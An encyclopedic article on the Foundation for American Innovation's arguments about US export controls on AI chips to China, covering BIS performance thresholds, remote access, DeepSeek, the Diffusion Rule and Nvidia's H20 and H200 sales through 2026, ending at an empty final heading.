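# The Foundation for American Innovation on AI Chip Export Controls and Competition with China

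## FAI and the chip export controls up to 2024

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is an American think tank on the technology-minded right. Since 2024 it has pressed the US government to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. AI chips are processors, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, that perform the huge numbers of multiplications AI models require. The United States restricts their sale through export controls, which require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. FAI's early letters to Congress mostly assumed that chip controls were justified and focused on their weaknesses, such as a short-staffed BIS and Chinese firms' ability to rent chips instead of buying them.

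FAI began in 2014 as Lincoln Network, which held events to bring together people from Washington and Silicon Valley. It took its present name on April 25, 2023. By then it also had a policy research staff and a team that builds software. In *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, Graves and Johnson (2023) listed strategic competition between the United States and China among its main research subjects. Zach Graves was FAI's executive director at the time, and Garrett Johnson was its co-founder and chairman.

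Samuel Hammond has made most of FAI's arguments about chips. He joined as senior economist in 2023, according to *FAI's 2023 Annual Report* (2024). His degrees are in economics, and he had been an economist for the Canadian government and then director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he remains a senior fellow. He is now FAI's director of AI policy and chief economist, and his FAI profile, *Samuel Hammond*, lists his subjects as AI and the effect of new technologies on institutions.

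### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips as a class on October 7, 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it justified the restrictions by citing China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of harnessing civilian technology for the armed forces. If any civilian buyer may pass what it learns or owns to the military, a seller's promise that the chips are for civilian use offers little assurance. BIS therefore based the controls more on the chip and the country than on the particular customer.

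A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its export controls. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a company needs a license to ship a covered chip to China, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS extended the license requirement to other countries through which it feared chips might reach China. For those countries it presumes approval, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China or another country subject to the presumption of denial. Companies also need a license to ship covered chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country.

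Whether a chip falls under the rule depends first on its performance threshold. BIS measures what it calls total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. The formula includes it because a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which figure the maker published. When multiplied by bit length, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800, which is the threshold. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. It ignores the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips over zeros.

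Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion, for a score of 148 × 16, or about 2,370. These figures are consistent with an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips at the research organization RAND. He said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that the H20 has a seventh of the H100's computing speed.

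Nvidia kept the H20 at half the threshold because of a second test, performance density, which BIS added in 2023. A chip's performance density is its total processing performance divided by the area of its silicon in square millimeters. Without this test, a buyer could get around the threshold by buying a larger number of smaller chips. For example, five chips that each score 2,000 would together have slightly more processing performance than two chips at the threshold of 4,800. If each of the five had 300 square millimeters of silicon, its density would be 6.7, and it would need a license because BIS controls any chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.

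Below that is another band for data-center chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. It covers chips that score 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. A seller doesn't need a license for chips in this band if it notifies BIS beforehand and BIS doesn't object within 25 days. The H20 scores about 2,370, just over one percent below the 2,400 threshold. To stay out of the second group, it needs a density below 3.2, which at that score requires more than 740 square millimeters of silicon. Nvidia met this condition with a very large chip, about 814 square millimeters, that runs far below what silicon of that size can do. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China with neither a license nor a notice.

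In 2023, BIS also dropped the 2022 rule's test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, as the National Law Review noted. Neither of the remaining tests covered memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its memory. Nvidia gave the H20 as much memory bandwidth as it could, about four terabytes per second, which is more than the H100 has. Training a model depends mainly on raw computing speed, but running a finished model depends heavily on memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but very good for running models, which is why its sale became a separate dispute in 2025.

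Because the threshold is fixed and chips keep getting faster, more of the chips on the market score above 4,800 each year, and in time chips for gaming and office machines would too. BIS partly anticipated this. To keep the new density tests from covering consumer products, it exempted chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. A fixed threshold also holds the best freely exportable chip at roughly the same performance while the chips above it improve. By Heim's comparison, the H20 had a seventh of the H100's computing speed but only a fourteenth of that of the next generation, Blackwell. For someone who wants China's AI developers to fall behind, the threshold is working as intended, at least for training.

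Some commenters on the 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doubted that it could work. One argued that China's weapons mostly run on older, domestically made chips, and that China would learn to make advanced ones anyway, though later and at greater cost. Another reported that the controls had already increased sales for Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS replied to the first that hypersonic missiles and weapons-design supercomputers do need advanced chips. It largely conceded the second point, but said it had chosen "gateway" goods that China needs and does not make for itself. That is a good argument as long as China still depends on foreign suppliers for those goods.

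### Hammond's case for a larger BIS

Hammond (2024) addressed whether BIS could enforce its export controls. In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, his testimony to the congressional subcommittee that sets the Commerce Department's budget, he asked for the full $223.4 million that BIS had requested for 2025, an increase of about $43 million. He called the controls "mission-critical" to competition with China and thought they had already hurt China.

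Citing a report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Hammond told the subcommittee that BIS had employed only one Mandarin speaker the year before and had since found a second. He said that at one point only one employee knew how to run the system the agency uses to publish its rules, and that its agents enforced the controls with "what amounts to Google searches and giant spreadsheets". License requests had doubled in ten years, he said, to 40,000 annually. He wanted part of the money to go to better data systems, with machine learning to process license requests and detect odd patterns in supply chains. He said the whole request came to less than one percent of the more than $50 billion that Congress had given the Commerce Department for the domestic chip industry in 2022.

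Hammond argued in his testimony that, because the threshold is fixed, the number of chips above it "will balloon", and he warned that leaks could become "a roaring torrent of illegal exports". Forecasters expected output of the H100 alone to triple in 2024. If one controlled chip in fifty reached a forbidden buyer, 10,000 out of 500,000 would leak. At the same rate, tripling output would raise that to 30,000. If the number of officials stayed the same, each would also have three times as many chips to track, so the share that leaked might rise too. The controls would therefore become more restrictive and harder to enforce each year as the number of chips above the threshold grew.

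The numbers in that example are invented, and Hammond did not estimate what share of chips leaks. He cited an analysis of procurement records that found Chinese military and state research institutes owned significant numbers of AI chips, which shows that chips leak but not how many. His argument still holds for any leak that grows with the trade. To get the missing figures, he said the subcommittee should require BIS to report on smuggling, sales through third parties and its own ability to stop them.

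He also wanted two issues assessed that extra staff could not fix: the use of "on-chip mechanisms" (features built into a chip that would help control who uses it) and remote access (renting time on chips in a data center elsewhere).

### Rented chips and exported models

Remote access is a gap in the law more than in its enforcement. An export control applies when goods cross a border or change hands. A Chinese company that rents H100s in a Singapore data center can train a model on them over the internet without importing or owning them. BIS did not regard the sale of cloud computing as an export, and this was still its position as of January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

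President Biden's 2023 order on AI told cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large or dangerous models on their machines. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, Hammond (2023) described this to a House subcommittee as an early form of "KYC for compute", meaning know-your-customer checks, like those banks must make, applied to processing power. He was wary of the requirement and asked Congress to keep the reporting from becoming cumbersome or spreading beyond its purpose, but nine months after testifying he put his name to a considerably stronger proposal.

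The Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), dated September 18, 2024 and addressed to the leaders of both parties in Congress, backed two bills. Hammond signed it with Evan Swarztrauber, a senior fellow at FAI, and four people from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Bull Moose Project, the Institute for Progress and the National Security Institute.

The first, the Remote Access Security Act, had passed the House on September 9. It would let BIS require licenses for remote access much as it does for exports. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2024) defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item on the government's control list, where the use may seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. One of its examples is training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons. The signatories called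 this authority "narrow and targeted". The test of serious risk does narrow it, but "foreign person" covers customers from every country, including allies, and BIS would decide most of the targeting.

The signatories' evidence that the gap mattered was uneven. They noted that imports of advanced chips had risen sharply in countries such as Singapore after the first controls, which allowed cloud companies there to sell access to Chinese customers. Import figures don't show who rents the chips, or even whether the chips stayed in Singapore. The signatories also cited press reports that Chinese state-affiliated firms had used controlled chips through American cloud services, which are more direct evidence. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended. A new version passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

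The second bill, the ENFORCE Act, dealt with AI models themselves. BIS could block sales of the chips used to train a model but had no clear authority over the model. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), an American company could therefore sell its most powerful system to a Chinese company without applying for a license. The bill would allow, but not oblige, BIS to require licenses, and would also let it regulate Americans' work with foreign AI laboratories. It covered systems that pose a serious risk to national security, including any that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do so, and expressly included model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds.

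Developers also publish weights when they release open models, and the bill met opposition over this. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned in May that BIS could use the bill to ban the publication of AI systems online, since anything on the internet is available abroad. BIS exempts "published" software only if people may pass it on without restriction. Many developers release their models for research only, or forbid harmful uses, and the four groups feared that such models would fall outside the exemption. They also raised First Amendment concerns, because an appeals court had held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

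The signatories of the September letter, who described themselves as supporters of open-source AI, called the concern "unfounded" because BIS already exempts open-source technology and does not treat publication as an export. This was a fair account of the rules at the time for models that anyone may copy and share. It was less certain for models released with conditions, though a ban on harmful uses does not obviously prohibit sharing the model. The ACLU and its allies claimed only that the exemption "may not" apply.

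The bill's text is a bigger problem for the reply. The exemption is in BIS's regulations, which BIS can change. The U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), as Michael McCaul and three colleagues introduced it, would have allowed license requirements for covered AI systems "including items that are not subject to control" under the existing law. That seems broad enough for a later administration to apply it to published weights. McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, promised in the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* that the bill was about closed systems and would not affect open-source models, but the introduced text contains no such limit.

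The signatories also answered that nobody would develop open-source systems specialized for things like bioweapons or hypersonic missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their letter, which predicts models with "powerful dual-use capabilities", including bioweapon design, within a few years. A general model of that kind would be dangerous without being specialized, and some developer might well publish one. If that happened, the bill's supporters would have to choose between controlling it and keeping their promise to open-source developers. They were right that BIS would decide case by case and that the bill didn't require it to restrict anything, but the critics feared that discretion. The ACLU and its allies had proposed a modest remedy, which was to add a sentence to the bill or the committee's report to tell BIS that "published" software includes open AI systems. If the supporters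 meant to keep their promise, they would have given up very little by accepting it. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but it never became law.

The signatories rejected the charge that controls hurt American industry. They argued that the United States leads in satellites and AI chips, which it controls strictly, while makers of solar panels and electric vehicles sold freely to China and lost their designs to Chinese rivals. This evidence is thin because America led in AI chips well before October 2022, so the controls cannot have produced the lead. The signatories also told Congress that the controls had "demonstrated effectiveness in hobbling China's AI industry", but did not say by how much. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to make many people doubt that claim.

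## DeepSeek and the Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

The Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. R1 cost 27 times less to run than OpenAI's competing model, o1, according to the national security site Lawfare. Within a week, DeepSeek had the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and on January 27 Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value.

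Much of the alarm came from the apparent cost of training V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. As DeepSeek had made clear, this covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy that CSIS cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers. Still, some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind after more than two years of controls. A ban on the best chips looked pointless if a few million dollars' worth of computing could produce a model this good.

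### FAI's reply

FAI responded on January 30 with *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a post with no named author. It repeats a complaint from Hammond's 2024 testimony that BIS enforces export controls using a giant spreadsheet, but that is not enough evidence to attribute the post to him.

FAI argued that the controls were meant mainly to limit the total compute available for training AI in China, not to stop individual projects. One good laboratory can keep up for a while with a stockpile of chips, but an industry needs enough for many laboratories, failed experiments and millions of users. When DeepSeek's app became popular, the company suffered outages and stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a lack of computing capacity was a far more likely cause.

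This is a reasonable account of what chip controls can do, but it differs from the military reason BIS gave in 2022. An army might gain a great deal from one good model. The argument also implies that no single Chinese success can be evidence against the controls, so testing them requires measuring China's total compute.

FAI next argued that the controls had barely begun to constrain China. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia reduced the link speed and left the processing power almost unchanged. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion worth of products to China, not all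 of them AI chips.

New chips take two or three years to develop and reach their users, so FAI expected the gap to widen as China's stockpile aged and American companies installed Blackwell chips. The performance threshold is less than a third of the H100's score, so the restriction is tighter than FAI suggested when it described the threshold as roughly the level of the H100.

FAI also argued that efficient training makes chips more valuable. It reasoned that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same gasoline, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. That is true only if people then drove more than ten times as far. When efficiency raises total demand, economists call it the Jevons paradox, and AI looked like an example in early 2025. After R1, the four largest American buyers of data-center equipment announced spending almost 50 percent above their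 record 2024 level, and the price of renting an H100 from Amazon rose.

DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to many more chips and keep their relative advantage. But the Ford analogy leaves out that efficiency also lowers the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. FAI accepted this elsewhere in the post, where it expected models as good as those of 2024 to spread "by default" and thought that attempts to license their release would probably fail. Chip controls may therefore keep China behind the best American models, but they can't stop it from gaining a particular dangerous ability for long.

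The post's last argument was that without controls, "tens of millions" of Nvidia's best GPUs would begin flowing into China, which had just announced a plan to invest one trillion yuan (about $139 billion) in AI data centers. FAI predicted that China's army and state companies would hoard the chips, and that China would then overtake the United States because it faces fewer obstacles to building power supplies and data centers.

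FAI made three proposals to prevent this. The first was to control the H20, whose fast memory suits it to running models. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim made the same case in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Reasoning models use more computing power when they answer, and the H20 gave Chinese companies a way around a December 2024 ban on exporting high-bandwidth memory. The Trump administration blocked H20 exports to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July.

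FAI's second proposal was to cover remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Like the September 2024 letter, the post pointed to Singapore, which accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's projected revenue. According to CSIS, Nvidia billed 18 percent of a year's revenue to Singapore but shipped only 2 percent there, so most of the chips sold through Singapore never reached a Singaporean data center.

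BIS eventually acted without the new law. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), on November 19, 2026, it began requiring a license to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers already above it had 90 days to get a license.

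The third proposal, to modernize BIS, largely followed Hammond's 2024 testimony. FAI added ways to verify a chip's location and a whistleblower program.

### Whether scarcity helped DeepSeek

A day before FAI's post, Brookings had drawn the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). It argued that the controls were speeding up the progress they were meant to slow, because Chinese engineers without enough of the best hardware look for more efficient methods. American engineers with plenty of chips feel little pressure to do the same. Brookings also thought it inevitable that China would one day make its own leading chips, and China would then have both the chips and the more efficient methods. The Hinrich Foundation (2025) likewise argued that denying China technology had pushed its companies toward cheaper approaches.

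This is partly true. CSIS accepted that DeepSeek had concentrated on methods suited to the H800's slower links. FAI also granted that necessity had forced DeepSeek to find new techniques, but replied that nobody would expect Meta or OpenAI to do better after giving up 90 percent of their computing resources.

It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's engineers improved faster than they would have with more chips. Lin and Heim wrote that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months for 12 years. After those 18 halvings, a task that once needed about 262,000 chips would need one. Companies with abundant chips produced most of that progress. CSIS found that DeepSeek's gains continued the trend without drastic acceleration, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. If scarcity were a powerful cause of innovation,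 DeepSeek's results should be well above the trend.

Brookings did not mention that scarcity also makes better methods harder to find, because engineers find them by running experiments and can run fewer experiments with fewer chips. RAND added that if a lack of compute produced better innovation, poor startups would lead the field. This argument is less convincing, because Brookings had claimed only that scarcity encourages efficiency, and startups lack money and staff as well as chips.

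DeepSeek wasn't especially short of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s, as well as 10,000 older A100s, which they had bought before the controls began. V3 is weak evidence for both sides because DeepSeek could lawfully buy nearly the best chips in the world, so it isn't a test of what a strict ban would do or how well engineers work under one.

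### The compute gap in 2026

FAI had predicted that America's lead in AI hardware would become "clear and compounding". Better evidence on this was available by 2026. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, cited the Institute for Progress's estimates of that year's AI chip output. The estimates are in B300-equivalents, which count each chip as a multiple or fraction of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell model. The United States would produce about 6.89 million and Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, between 62,000 and 160,000, so American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

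The Institute for Progress is not neutral, since one of its staff signed the September 2024 letter with Hammond. But even if Huawei made ten times the institute's upper estimate, it would still make less than a quarter as much as the United States. Feith also told the committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

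These figures match FAI's forecast about hardware, but they don't show that the ban on selling chips to China caused the gap. Huawei's main handicap is that its manufacturing partner can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which fall under separate controls on chipmaking equipment. If anything, a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers. The estimates do show that China can't soon replace the banned chips. This also weakens Brookings' forecast, at least for the next few years, because China has efficient methods but still lacks a large domestic supply of leading chips.

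Chinese companies can also use much more compute than Huawei produces. Feith cited an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's compute. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. Even so, leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described access to advanced chips as their main constraint, according to Feith. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the chip bans were. Companies that want chips have a reason to complain about the bans, though admitting a weakness could worry their customers and investors.

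CSIS's comparison of R1 with American models of mid-2024 implied that Chinese models lagged by roughly half a year. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by the American AI developer Anthropic, instead cited growth in training compute, which since late 2021 had been about fivefold a year at American laboratories and threefold at Chinese ones. If those rates continued for three years, the American advantage in training compute would grow by a factor of (5/3)³, or about 4.6. Chinese models wouldn't necessarily fall behind at the same rate, because Chinese laboratories also practice distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chip estimates therefore do not show how far Chinese models trailed in 2026, or whether a lead in compute would secure a lead in AI, as FAI claimed.

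FAI's scenario of "tens of millions" of GPUs suddenly flowing into China doesn't fit known production. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and Chinese companies ordered another 1.3 million before the April 2025 ban, by Anthropic's figures. At the 2026 rate of output, China would have to buy everything the United States produced for almost three years to get 20 million B300-equivalents. It could get more physical chips if many were slower models, but money would also limit how many it could buy. Anthropic valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each. At that price, China's entire $139 billion plan would buy about six million, with nothing left for buildings or electricity.

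The warning doesn't depend on such a large number, though. CSIS noted that Nvidia could sell every chip its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, could make. Each chip sold to China was therefore unavailable to another customer, usually an American one. Suppose that one million of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents went to China in 2026. Even on the upper estimate for Huawei, China's new supply would rise from 160,000 to 1.16 million, while 5.89 million would remain for everyone else. The ratio would fall from 43:1 to about 5:1. This effect would shrink if manufacturers caught up with demand.

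### The Diffusion Rule

FAI wrote that its proposals would "buttress" a much larger measure, the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued two weeks earlier. The rule extended license requirements for advanced chips to almost the whole world and created a new control on the weights of the most powerful AI models. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes its three groups of countries:

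- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could get chips almost without restriction.
- About 150 other countries, including India, Israel and Brazil, could get them only within limits.
- About two dozen arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained under the existing strict controls, as did Macau.

The rules were most complex for the middle group. A company there could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Each country could receive the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could exceed these caps if BIS approved them as trusted operators. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

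Anthropic supported the rule chiefly because of smuggling. Chinese buyers were setting up shell companies in countries where chips needed no license, and a worldwide license requirement would leave them fewer countries to buy through. Anthropic also feared that foreign subsidies would draw data centers out of the United States, as solar panel and battery production had left. It wanted one part of the rule to be stricter, because a buyer could still place a $40 million order without review. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, as it competes with Chinese laboratories and needs many scarce chips itself.

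Brookings objected that the limits would shut out most of the middle group. A cloud company could use 21 of its permitted 25 percent by reaching the 7 percent limit in three large markets, which would leave little for the other countries. Brookings argued that those countries would then build supply chains without the United States. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, warned that the rule would force countries to choose between America and China when only America was threatening to cut them off. It also complained that American companies with closed models would face controls that didn't apply to open models.

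The fear that buyers would turn to China looks less pressing because Huawei can't meet demand at home and so has few chips to offer Brazil or India. Countries that felt mistreated could stay resentful, however, and might buy Chinese chips once there were enough.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) proposed a compromise that would have kept the three country groups but moved countries such as Israel and Poland into the top one, raised India's cap and dropped the 7 percent limit. To deter smuggling, it would have cut the license-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300. These changes would have addressed several of the allies' complaints while keeping the worldwide license requirement.

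FAI's position was more limited than Anthropic's. It did not oppose the Diffusion Rule and presented its proposals as reinforcing it. But it described the rule as "a complex compliance framework" for allocating data-center investment around the world, and it preferred controls on the H20 and remote access because they were simple and aimed only at China.

### The repeal and the license gap

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. No statement by FAI or Hammond on the decision has turned up, so the January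 post is the best available guide to FAI's view.

A year later BIS had produced neither. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, although BIS was acting as if it were not.

This half-repeal created confusion about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded the 2023 license requirement for these subsidiaries into a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, it didn't explain whether the older one still applied. Sellers could conclude that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, was now free to buy Blackwell chips.

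BIS addressed the question on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It wrote that the 2023 requirement still applied because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wrote in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that with this guidance the Commerce Department had "belatedly acknowledged" more than a year of purchases without licenses. The guidance contains no such admission. BIS maintained that the requirement had applied all along, which would make any unlicensed sales violations.

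The number of chips involved is uncertain. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) quotes one unnamed industry source who put it in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips "at scale". Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because a separate letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get licenses. That letter may not have bound the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers and resell them. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but data-center construction was also booming there. BIS let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

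The confusion gives some support to FAI's preference for simple rules. The 2023 requirement was a narrow measure against Chinese companies, and it became uncertain only after the Biden administration made it part of a worldwide system. But BIS could have avoided the problem in May 2025 with a sentence like the one it published a year later.

A second gap concerned foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Reports in 2024 revealed that TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain the chips' circuits, for Huawei in violation of the controls. A January 2025 rule therefore required foundries to check their customers more carefully. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this rule relied on the license requirement that BIS had stopped enforcing.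 She warned that without that requirement, foundries could again make advanced chips for unvetted middlemen.

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in the same November 2026 rule that covered remote access. The new rule also narrowed the ways foundries could treat a chip as exempt. Because of the risk of diversion, it imposed license requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Before the repeal, the Carnegie Endowment had warned that country-by-country controls would push smugglers out of Southeast Asia to new places, perhaps in Latin America, and force the government to keep adding countries.

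## Nvidia's sales to China and chipmaking equipment, April 2025 to January 2026

While the Trump administration was abandoning the Diffusion Rule, it also changed what Nvidia could sell directly to China. In April 2025 it stopped exports of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. On July 14, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of new licenses. *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips* (Li, 2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would lift its ban on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons.

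Under an August deal with the administration, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips, according to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that this made security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". He had a point, because the payment does not change whether a chip would help China's army, and if the chip is harmless, there is no security reason to require a license.

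Chinese officials warned companies in government-related work against using the chips, and regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained security risks. In September, the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia products, according to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*.

### Hammond's objection to the H20

FAI had called for controls on the H20 in January 2025, and Hammond argued for them that spring. TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025) summarizes his April 8 interview with the technology talk show TBPN, about a week before news of the ban. He argued that hardware was America's only structural advantage in AI because China was adding electricity supply much faster. He also thought the Commerce Department was too distracted by tariffs to block $16 billion of H20 orders.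 AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* quotes his prediction that, without controls, "tens of billions of dollars" of GPUs would flow into China and American leadership in AI would "begin to evaporate".

On July 28, Hammond and 19 others asked Lutnick to restore the ban, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. Hammond was the only signatory from FAI. The letter lists the signatories' affiliations, but these don't seem to commit their organizations. For example, Michael Brown is listed under ITIF, which later defended the sale of a much better chip.

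The signatories and the administration disagreed about how good the H20 was. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called it a "heavily deprecated chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). The signatories replied that it beats even the H100 at inference (running a finished model). Both descriptions are partly true, because the H20 is weak at training but strong at inference. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba evidently didn't consider it obsolete, since they had placed the $16 billion of orders.

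The signatories also expected China's military to use the chips, and cited a US official's statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported it. They warned that the reversal might encourage Beijing to demand more concessions. Less than five months later, Washington offered a far stronger chip, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips.

### The H200 decision and actual sales

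On December 8, 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Boak (2025), in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*, noted that Trump had not included the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The government would take 25 percent this time. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), described the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20 and well suited to both training and running large models.

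BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 by agreeing to review license applications case by case. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes two of the conditions. A seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The seller must also certify that its exports will not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from chips for American users. The institute estimated that the volume limit would allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

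The government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. This arrangement probably exists because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Few of the chips reached China. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January that H200s were "not permitted", and that the government told technology companies to halt their orders. The government later let a handful of companies import some. According to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), the first shipments came in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, and made up less than one percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-center revenue.

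Sales rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter. But on November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

At the reported price of $27,000 each, sales in those two quarters would be at most about 120,000 chips. Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million by January. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in its reported sales to China.

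### Would sales make China dependent?

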